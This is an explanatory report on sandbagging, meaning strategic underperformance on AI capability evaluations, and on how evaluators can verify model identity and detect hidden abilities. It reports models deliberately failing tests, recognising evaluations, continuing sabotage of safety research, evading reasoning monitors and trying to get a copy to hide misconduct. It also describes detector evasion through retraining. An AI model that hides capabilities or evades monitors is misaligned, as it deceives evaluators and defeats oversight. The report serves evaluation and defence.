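Under Song's FlashProve-Next design, the developer would commit to the model's weights, their number format, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the stopping rules. The developer could keep the hidden prompts secret while proving that they hadn't changed. The first version doesn't cover content from other models, including external classifiers, although Song suggests committing to each of those models separately. The evaluator would then still need evidence that every answer had passed through the right classifier and that a router hadn't sent the request elsewhere.

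A cryptographic commitment can prove that a model's secret instructions stayed the same, but those instructions could still make the model do badly on biology questions. An evaluator should therefore read them before relying on the commitment.

### Ordinary numerical differences

Rounding differences between servers can change one token of an answer and then everything after it, which rules out exact matching. These differences arise because the order of operations can change a rounded result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1.

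FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so it gives the same result every time. But this version is a slightly different model. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable and Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. If differences occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, the two versions would write the same 100-token answer less than once in 1,000 attempts (0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009).

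Models that word their answers differently can still have similar abilities. On two standard benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic, Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Still, if customers get the ordinary version, an evaluator who tests the whole-number version has tested a different model. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone or show that the two behave alike in the ways that matter.

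TOPLOC and FlashProve-Next accept ordinary arithmetic and allow for small differences, but it is difficult to choose how much difference to allow. Under its default settings, FlashProve-Next checks 315 random pieces of the work and does not guarantee catching a provider that falsifies just under half of the computation or tokens. Lowering that threshold to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song, an independent researcher, has proved individual responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using 450 seconds of GPU time for each, and has tried parts of the system on larger models.

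Song chose the defaults to catch providers that cheat to save money, for example by using a smaller model or skipping layers. A developer that wanted to hide a dangerous ability could pay for the full computation and change only the few tokens that contain the crucial step of an attack. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee, so a tolerance that works well for billing disputes can be much too loose for a safety test.

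### Identity and honest behaviour

A proof of identity shows only which model produced an answer. If a developer trains a model to underperform on dangerous tasks, commits to its weights and releases exactly those weights, every attestation, proof and fingerprint will be valid, but the evaluator will still underestimate the model's dangerous capabilities.

The commitment would still be useful if someone later found the hidden ability in the released model. The evaluator could show that it had tested the same weights, so the developer couldn't blame a difference between versions. That might discourage a developer that cares about its reputation, but it wouldn't protect the public before the ability was found.

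The safety claim determines what the commitment has to include. For a claim about what a thief could do with the stolen model, the weights and their number format are enough. If the evaluator tested a helpful-only variant with different weights, that variant needs its own commitment, and showing that one model came from the other would take evidence about the training as well as the two commitments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but they focus on checking how much computing a developer used.

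A claim about what customers can get from the product requires a commitment that covers the whole served model: the weights of every model that can answer, the router's rules, the hidden instructions, the filters and their thresholds, the reasoning budget, the sampling and stopping rules, and the software that connects the model to its tools.

The evaluator also needs to know that no public request can bypass the committed system, so the random checks have to continue after release. If the model can search the web, the developer can commit to the software that fetches pages but not to the contents of those pages.

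## What a sandbagged model is

Suppose Larch's model could complete 23 of the 40 practice break-ins, but Larch had trained it to fail all but two. If Larch then released the same weights that the evaluators tested, proof that the two sets of weights matched would not reveal the deception.

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of sandbagging, defined it as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. One way to make this definition exact is to compare two scores. Let s_test be the model's average score on the test, the only one of the two that the evaluator sees. Let s_free be the average score the model would get with the same tools, prompts and computing budget if the result had no consequences. The model is sandbagging if s_test is below s_free because of what a high score would lead to, such as a delayed release or stricter safeguards.

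Sandbagging is one of several possible explanations for a score of two out of 40:

| Explanation | Could the model do better? | Does anyone, or the model, want a low score? | What the evaluator might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | No | No | Sensible attempts that fail |
| Refusal | Yes | No | The model declines and says so |
| Poor elicitation | Yes | No | Runs that stop when the token budget runs out |
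| Sandbagging | Yes | Yes | Sensible-looking attempts that fail |

Sandbagging is hard to rule out because it can look the same as inability. Cheating, which METR often saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, raises a score instead of lowering it.

A sandbagged model usually does badly only at the dangerous tasks, because a model that did badly at everything would be useless to customers and would puzzle the evaluator.

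### Passwords and defeat devices

A developer could sandbag a test by handing over a weaker checkpoint and releasing a stronger one, but the identity checks already described are designed to catch that. It could also use the same weights for the test and the release, and make the model perform worse only when the input contains a trigger, meaning some feature that distinguishes tests from other use.

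In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. Each trained model then behaved like the weaker one for anyone who didn't know the password, so an evaluator who gave it a hard programming problem would get a plausible but wrong solution instead of a refusal.

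To test elicitation methods, researchers have trained models to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. In principle, training can tie good answers to any regular feature of the input, not just a password. The resulting rule is spread across the model's weights, so even an auditor with a full copy can't read it the way a programmer reads a line of code.

Van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could also underperform selectively. They told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and normally on harmless ones, and both models largely did so. The researchers then password-locked smaller models using artificial questions, and found that the models also hid what they knew on a separate benchmark of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Some models could aim for a particular score, which would help a sandbagging model because a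 small drop in score attracts less attention than a large one. The researchers were less successful at making a model reproduce the answers a weaker model would give. In all of these experiments the models were instructed or trained to underperform, so the results don't show that models do so unprompted.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a trigger of this sort. The cars' software recognised an official emissions test from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and engine running time, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found high emissions the year before by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

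That method would not transfer easily to AI models. The cars polluted during ordinary driving, so anyone who measured their emissions on the road could find the problem. A model that underperforms only on questions about weapons can answer millions of ordinary questions without showing any sign of it. The researchers could also get the cars without Volkswagen's help, whereas only the developer has a closed model before release. And engineers at Volkswagen and its suppliers deliberately programmed the cars to behave differently in tests, while a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it.

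### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale on 9 June 2026, gave worse answers under certain conditions without telling the user. It launched with classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, for several sensitive subjects. If a request concerned hacking or biology, the system passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. If it concerned building frontier language models, Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic's original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, said that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not switch to another model.

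Anthropic said the system could do this by altering the prompt, adding a steering vector (a fixed adjustment to the model's internal signals as it works), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its examples of the work it meant were designing training infrastructure and designing AI chips.

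Anthropic was worried about speeding up rival developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but the companies it most wanted to slow down were also the most willing to break those terms.

The announcement was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and within hours researchers were attacking it on social media. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

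Anthropic backed down by the next day. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users' probing. It said an invisible safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which allowed an earlier launch with very few false alarms. Anthropic called the choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

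The episode shows that a developer can selectively degrade a model's answers in a product on general sale. This took some work, because early prototypes made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress. Anthropic monitored for this until the launched version no longer increased those signs. An outsider might notice little of this. The change affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had about a 26% chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰), and one mediocre answer wouldn't have stood out. Forethought adds that a developer could switch such changes on and off quickly or apply them to a single person, and wouldn't have to disclose them.

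Still, it is a poor example of deceiving an evaluator. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on the day of release, though inconspicuously. The safeguard was triggered by the subject of a request, not by signs of a test, and it targeted people building rival models. Nothing suggests that METR or UK AISI received degraded answers in their pre-release work. The policy also ended too soon to show whether users would have discovered it on their own.

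### Telling a test from real use

A model could also hold back on its own, with no trigger from the developer. To do so selectively, it would need some way to recognise tests.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of clue that a model could use to recognise a test. The task itself might be suspicious, or the setting might look fake because of an odd user or an implausible response from a tool. They collected records of UK AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers ran the same tasks in a simulation, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the user and the tools. Since the tasks matched, any remaining clue had to come mainly from the setting. They showed models a real record beside a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test.

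Most of the Claude models tested did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all of the models more readily identified the simulations as tests when the tasks offered chances to sabotage AI safety research. The improved setting helped much less with these tasks because the tasks themselves were unusual.

In those sabotage scenarios, output from the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

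By June 2026, UK AISI had a more realistic simulation, which relied partly on token probabilities that Anthropic doesn't offer the public. Even so, Mythos 5 could tell real records from synthetic copies 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8, 72% for Mythos Preview and 60% for Opus 4.7. Yet in the main sabotage test, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. How often a model mentions testing is therefore a poor measure of whether it can recognise a test.

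An accuracy of 84% at spotting tests may be too low for a model to sandbag during ordinary work, where few requests are tests. Suppose a model correctly flags 84% of tests and wrongly flags 16% of real requests, and that one request in 1,000 is a test. Only about 0.5% of the requests it flags would be tests. If it held back on all of them, it would do poor work on 16% of real requests, and users would probably complain.

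This protection is much weaker for dangerous tasks. Real requests to plan a biological attack are presumably very rare, so most detailed requests of that kind may well be tests. A model could hold back on all of them and still serve almost every honest customer well. It would then seem harmless after release too, until someone stole the weights and trained it to stop holding back, or the model used the ability for its own purposes.

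### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without acting differently. Researchers call a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. The evidence so far indicates that recent models are not fully invariant, but most of the measured changes involve misconduct rather than hidden ability.

Anthropic tested this in Mythos 5 by weakening internal signals connected with evaluation awareness. It used 200 scenarios, chosen partly because they often led the model to mention testing. Weakening a signal associated with behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. For example, it more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. Weakening two other signals had smaller and less consistent effects. Anthropic also weakened five unrelated signals for comparison,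 and warned that the targeted signals might carry other information too.

The newest models seem to act more often on the belief that they are being tested. A judging model gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a high score for evaluation awareness on 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that readings of the model's internal signals linked its belief about being tested to a specific choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the effect changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour from the public model than from the audited one.

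*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how Claude models behave when told they are being tested. The experiment gave the models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and these figures come from one environment and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most telling of those in an earlier post. If the result holds up, an evaluator who tells Fable 5.2 it is in a test could get a much better impression of its honesty than a customer would.

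*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) provides direct evidence that a model will hide an ability. Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test. Just before the test, the model read a document saying that a score above 50% would lead its developer to remove its skill at arithmetic. It deliberately gave wrong answers, although nobody had told it to. Real evaluations rarely make the consequence of a high score so obvious. But models now learn a great deal about safety testing from their training data, so a future model might hide an ability without reading such a document.

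Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts of Mythos 5's dangerous-capability tests. Claude Mythos Preview graded each transcript, and a researcher read the nine with the highest scores for sandbagging or other worrying signs. In two, a helpful-only variant decided not to try too hard to design DNA that would evade safety screening. In six, it considered refusing but went ahead. In the ninth, the model declined to use a trick that would have inflated its score.

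The two cases of reduced effort fall between refusal and sandbagging. The model held back because the task seemed harmful and not, as far as its reasoning shows, to mislead the evaluator about its abilities. In at least one transcript, it also warned that the design it produced would not get past modern screening. The reduced effort still matters for measuring capability, because developers make helpful-only variants so that concerns about harm won't lower the score. Anthropic judged that the effect on its conclusions was probably small.

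Only 740 of the transcripts came from AI research and hacking tests of Mythos 5 itself, and the reviewers found no worrying sandbagging in those. If the grader caught every case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.4%. But the grader could read only what the model wrote, so it could have missed a deliberate mistake if the model didn't write down its reason. The grader was also an earlier model from the same developer, so it might share the tested model's blind spots.

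UK AISI found some concealment when it prompted for it. It started models off in the middle of sabotaging safety research by writing the first steps for them. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for the two Opus models. When the steps included written reasoning, Mythos 5's own reasoning conflicted with its output in 69% of the cases where it continued. UK AISI cautions that models may never meet such a situation in real use, and it found no sabotage without the prompting.

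When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model reason substantially about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. But the model also cheated openly, which is hard to reconcile with careful, hidden underperformance.

### Why a developer might want a low score

Developers usually want high scores, but they may prefer low ones on tests of dangerous abilities. A high score can oblige a developer to add safeguards or tighten security before release. These measures cost money, may delay the launch, and annoy customers when new filters block harmless work. A low score might also keep regulators away, or stop competitors from learning how far the developer has got.

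A developer would have to weigh these gains against the difficulty of hiding an ability it also wants to sell. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so locking a model's hacking ability may also damage its programming. Building the lock would involve engineers, training runs and internal messages, and any of the engineers could tell a journalist. After release, thousands of users would probe the model, and one of them might find the hidden ability.

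A developer that misleads evaluators also takes some legal risk. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties for large developers of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that respond to European Commission requests with misleading information. Neither law is aimed mainly at what a developer tells a private evaluator such as METR, where the obvious remedy would be a contract claim. A developer selling shares could also face claims from investors who relied on its safety reports.

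A fine of $1 million is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the damage to its reputation would probably be much larger. Anthropic lost goodwill among its allies over a disclosed measure that affected 0.03% of traffic. A developer that had secretly rigged a safety test could expect far more damage. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 over its cheating on emissions tests and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

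A developer that wants a reassuring report also has easier options. It can offer three days of access instead of three weeks, set a low token limit, or decline to supply a helpful-only variant. Each weakens the test without requiring the developer to lie. This is probably the best reason to think deliberate sandbagging by developers is rare now. Sandbagging would become more tempting if long, thorough tests became compulsory and a bad result could block a release.

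There seems to be no publicly documented case of a developer giving a pre-release evaluator a deliberately weakened model. The closest cases differ because Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick looked better than the released version, and the resellers that served the wrong models were cheating customers rather than evaluators. But evaluators have had few ways to detect a deliberately weakened model. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it took OpenAI's word that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that no developer has done this.

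## Methods for detecting sandbagging

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is harder to detect than most misconduct because the evaluator has to compare the model's performance with an ability that may be unknown. The evaluator can look for signs that the model failed deliberately, or try to raise its score with a method that would do little for a model that was already trying.

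Researchers test these methods on models they have trained or instructed to underperform. UK AISI ran the most elaborate public test of this kind, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025).

### UK AISI's auditing game

The game had two teams of three or four people each. The red team fine-tuned five models and chose the evaluation tasks: reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking puzzles, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

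The red team locked two of the five models with passwords. To show that the ability was still there, each locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it. The three models that were not sandbagging could score no more than five points below the models they came from. The red team could also train unusual behaviors into any of the five to mislead the blue team.

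The blue team received the weights, the test transcripts and a small model it knew to be honest, Llama 3.1 8B. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed. To win, it had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for both sandbagging models and at most 50% for each honest one. Taylor and colleagues think these thresholds led the team to exaggerate its credences.

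| Model | What the red team had made | Credence without training | Credence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks by imitating Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking puzzles; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
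| Yew | Honest; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", though Cedar was sandbagging. It was right about Oak, but partly by luck, since it was most confident that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning puzzles, where Oak was not. With training, it judged two of the five correctly. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it missed Oak and wrongly accused the other two honest models.

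Yew was a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a larger model to do better than the reference, so it mistook Yew's ordinary failures for signs of sandbagging. Pre-release evaluators also expect a new model to beat its predecessor, and could make the same mistake if it doesn't.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Sandbagging well takes some planning. A model has to work out whether it is being tested, how far to hold back and which mistakes will look natural. If it does this planning in writing, a person or another model can read the plan. Evaluators need the full reasoning text, as well as the final answers, to make this check.

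In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detection on 13 models that UK AISI had trained to hide something, such as the fact that they were deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English. A language model that read their reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The result probably overstates the detector's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning text to confirm that the models were lying.

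Evaluators can sometimes detect sandbagging from a model's final answers alone. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write subtly faulty code when a prompt suggested a safety evaluation. A second model that saw only the code and a short justification could reliably distinguish the sandbagging model from smaller, weaker models that weren't sandbagging.

Reading a model's reasoning works less well for detecting sandbagging on hard tasks, where mistakes are more plausible. UK AISI noticed this in earlier experiments, described in *White box control at UK AISI*. Models can also learn to conceal sandbagging. Li and Siegel found in 2025 that models instructed to sandbag, and told that a monitor would read their reasoning, evaded the monitor 16% to 36% of the time.

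In the auditing game, Cedar was sandbagging, but the blue team found no suspicious passages in its transcripts. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce the small model's probabilities for each next word, so it made the kind of mistakes an honest weak model makes, without having to reason about them. An automated reader also wrongly flagged Baobab, an honest model, partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to 50% that Baobab might have been aiming for 50%.

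Cedar's sandbagging required deliberate training. Taylor and colleagues think a current model without such training probably could not reliably sandbag undetected, though they give no strong assurance of this.

### Odd patterns in answers and scores

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can still look for patterns that a real lack of ability wouldn't produce. Clinical psychologists do this with patients who may be faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test scores about as well as guessing would, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and avoids them. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and a score of 10 or lower would occur by luck only about once in 7,000 tests.

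*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform, and found that they mostly favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. Llama 3 8B picked options E and F for 58% of its answers, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Favouring certain positions is also a sign of sandbagging, and an evaluator can check for it by shuffling the options. But a more capable model could easily spread its wrong answers across all the positions.

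Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on related tasks. If a model programs very well but fails easy hacking puzzles, the evaluator has reason to look closer. The red team made Cedar underperform broadly so that no such gap would stand out. The red team also included tic-tac-toe because the small reference model scored a surprisingly high 97% on it, which made larger honest models look as if they were holding back.

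The evaluator can also ask the same question in different ways. *Playing dumb* describes a set of biosecurity questions, each written once like an exam question and once like a casual query. When leading models were instructed to sandbag, their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two versions.

*Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) compares a model's answers to several paraphrases of one question by converting each answer into a vector and averaging the distances between the vectors. A model that lacks an ability tends to make similar mistakes each time, while a model that is sandbagging has to make up a new wrong answer for each paraphrase, so its answers differ more.

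In another paper, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, the same researchers (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) report that the consistency check caught 67% of sandbagging with 5% false alarms. They also tested a detector trained on honest and deceptive text. It caught 89% when the two kinds of text came from different models but 2% when they came from the same one, because it had learned to recognise which model was writing. The consistency check does better, but it might miss sandbagging by a model like Cedar, whose errors copy those of a real weaker model and may be just as consistent.

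These methods also work less well when someone is trying to beat them. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained a small model to fail maths problems whenever the prompt contained a marker announcing an audit. A detector that compared the style of the model's answers with and without the marker at first had an AUC of 0.978. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen sandbagged answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers then identified which features of the text had revealed the sandbagging, changed the training data and retrained the model. After two rounds the AUC was 0.560, and the marker still cut accuracy from 42.5% to 2.5%. Each retraining in a later series took less than four minutes.

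Anyone who knew the marker could have caught this model by comparing its accuracy with and without the marker. The experiment shows only that the style of the answers no longer revealed the sandbagging, but a real evaluator wouldn't know the marker and might have little other evidence.

### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights normally make it worse. Tice and colleagues found that they sometimes make a sandbagging model better, presumably because the noise disrupts whatever is holding the ability back before it destroys the ability itself. The evaluator needs to be able to alter the weights, but doesn't need any correct answers to train on. It adds noise of increasing strength σ, measures the accuracy each time and calculates the improvement ratio

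ξ = (highest accuracy at any σ) / (accuracy without noise)

A ratio well above 1 suggests sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the auditing game, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to show whether an individual model was sandbagging. The ratio is likely to be somewhat above 1 even for a model that isn't sandbagging, because it is calculated from the best of many noisy measurements. For models that had only been instructed to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

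*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. On a test of general knowledge, noise raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which had been told to fail, from about 27% to 56%. It slightly lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, which had also been told to fail. Two password-locked models scored only about 16% with noise, although each scored more than 50% when given five worked examples in the prompt. Noise worked better on the locked model that Jang and colleagues tested, whose accuracy rose at moderate noise levels before collapsing.

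Niyigaba and colleagues then replaced random damage with targeted damage. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers measured which heads tended to vary together when a model answered honestly, and which of them lost those connections when it was told to sandbag. They switched off the heads that had lost the most and trained a small number of new parameters in their place. This raised both password-locked models to about 52%, well above the results from noise or ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiment. However, a prompt with five worked examples did about as well, so the new method had no clear advantage over good prompting on these models.

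### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In the usual form it computes

score = w · a + b

where a is a list of activations, and w and b are values learned from examples. The blue team's probes learned from activations recorded while a model was making true or false statements as an honest or dishonest character. If dishonesty has a recognisable internal pattern, the probe should also find it when the model fails a test on purpose.

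Probes were arguably the blue team's best tool before it could train the models. Cedar's probe scores were clearly elevated on many tasks. But double negatives in Baobab's and Oak's answers also raised their scores, and the team found no clean way to correct for that. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on Cedar's elevated scores.

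Later experiments gave good reasons for caution about lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on token probabilities. Median balanced accuracies were 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probe had seemed to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms; the corrected figure was 73.2%.

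Anthropic got a similar result when it trained open-weight models to judge whether their own answers were lies. The AUC reached 0.95 for kinds of lies that appeared in training, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 for new kinds.

A probe can also learn to detect something other than sandbagging. Soopal and colleagues trained one to distinguish their sandbagging model from the original, and it did so perfectly. But it also flagged 99% of the examples from honest models with similar fine-tuning, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. When they used an honest fine-tuned model for comparison instead, the probe worked on that pair of models but met their standard on only one of five new training runs. Every model that developers release has been fine-tuned, so a probe with this flaw would be useless to an outside evaluator.

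### Training on correct answers

An evaluator can also fine-tune the suspect model on correct answers and test it again. Roger's 2025 talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* explains why this might work where prompting fails. A model has a lot of control over what it writes, but the training algorithm changes its weights without going through its reasoning. For example, models trained to refuse harmful requests can be very hard to persuade through prompting, but fine-tuning on about ten harmful examples is enough to make them comply.

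Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the full ability hidden in password-locked models. About a dozen correct solutions were enough for programming, but multiple-choice questions took hundreds because a single-letter answer carries so little information. Solutions from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability.

In the auditing game, a single correct demonstration from each task fully recovered the performance that both sandbagging models were hiding on that task. The blue team caught Cedar this way, but ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking puzzles, where it would have raised Oak's score by 35 points.

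Honest models also improved, which caused false alarms. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. Oak's score rose by 35 points, far more than the 13 points its password unlocked, so the size of an improvement is a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding.

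The demonstrations may have to come from the task in question. Oak, which was hiding only one skill, improved on the hacking puzzles only after training on a puzzle. Cedar, however, trained on one science question and also improved by 17 points on the puzzles and 41 on tic-tac-toe. Teaching the models not to refuse requests didn't help with either model.

The training prompts also have to match the test prompts. Soopal and colleagues trained their model on 50 correct maths solutions without the audit marker, and its accuracy with the marker fell from 4% to 1%. In a small earlier trial on another model, training on solutions that included the marker recovered 20 points of accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't know what might be triggering the underperformance should therefore train on prompts copied exactly from the test, including any hidden instructions and formatting.

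Some dangerous abilities have no good demonstrations to train on, perhaps because no human expert can do the task. The evaluator can then try reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This fails if the model never makes a good attempt, because there is nothing to strengthen. Jang and colleagues produced models that avoided good attempts and so kept scoring low throughout reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on correct solutions restored the models' programming ability within about 100 steps, even though the solutions came from a smaller model.

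Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was hiding an ability or needed a better example. They recommend that developers routinely train models on the test tasks before measuring dangerous capabilities.

### What a flag means

If sandbagging is rare, most of the models that a detector flags will be honest, even when the detector is fairly good. Suppose that 2% of models sandbag, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are sandbagging and the detector flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones. The probability that a flagged model is sandbagging is therefore

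16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

A model that passes has about a 0.4% chance of being a sandbagger, down from 2%.

These rates are hypothetical, but Lin and colleagues' 67% detection rate with 5% false alarms would give a similar result, about 21%. A probe that flags 99% of honest models would leave the probability that a flagged model is sandbagging unchanged at 2%. This probability also depends heavily on how common sandbagging is, which nobody knows. If 20% of models did it, a flag from the hypothetical detector would be right 80% of the time.

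A flag is thus a reason to investigate. The evaluator should first rule out ordinary explanations, such as refusals, answers in the wrong format and runs that hit the token limit. It can then try a second method. If the second method had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a model that both methods flagged would be a sandbagger about 84% of the time. However, errors often aren't independent. The probes and the automated transcript reader both flagged Baobab, for example. If the second method also flagged half of the honest models that the first had flagged, the figure would be only about 34%.

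The most useful next step is to train the model on correct answers and use the higher score in the risk assessment, whatever caused the lower one. If the developer won't allow training, the evaluator can report that the low score doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It is safer to publish the scores and what changed them than to accuse anyone of sandbagging based on one detector.

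Evaluators who find that a model scored below its ability still need to know why. If the model held back on its own, its results on other tests are also in doubt, and if the developer arranged it, the developer's assurances are in doubt too. The cause could also be innocent, such as a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge that only hid it. Training records, earlier checkpoints and the developer's internal scores would help an evaluator distinguish these cases.

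### What an ordinary API allows

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Possible through an ordinary API? |
|---|---|---|
| Score patterns and paraphrased questions | Answers | Yes |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Answers | Yes |
| Reading the reasoning | The full reasoning text | Only if the API returns it unedited |
| Training on correct answers | Fine-tuning of the tested model | Only if the developer offers it for that model |
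| Probes | Activations | No |
| Adding noise | Permission to alter the weights | No |
| Switching off attention heads | Permission to read and alter activations | No |

An evaluator with an ordinary API is therefore left mostly with the methods that Cedar defeated. Training on correct answers, the method that worked best, doesn't require a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for a broader arrangement that lets evaluators run any process on a model without being able to copy it. This arrangement would make every method in the table possible.

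The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. Under the Code, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes reasoning text, activations and token probabilities, where appropriate. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get activations by default whenever there is reasonable suspicion of sandbagging. Fine-tuning access would probably help them more at present, because probes have done poorly on trained models.

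### Laboratory models and real ones
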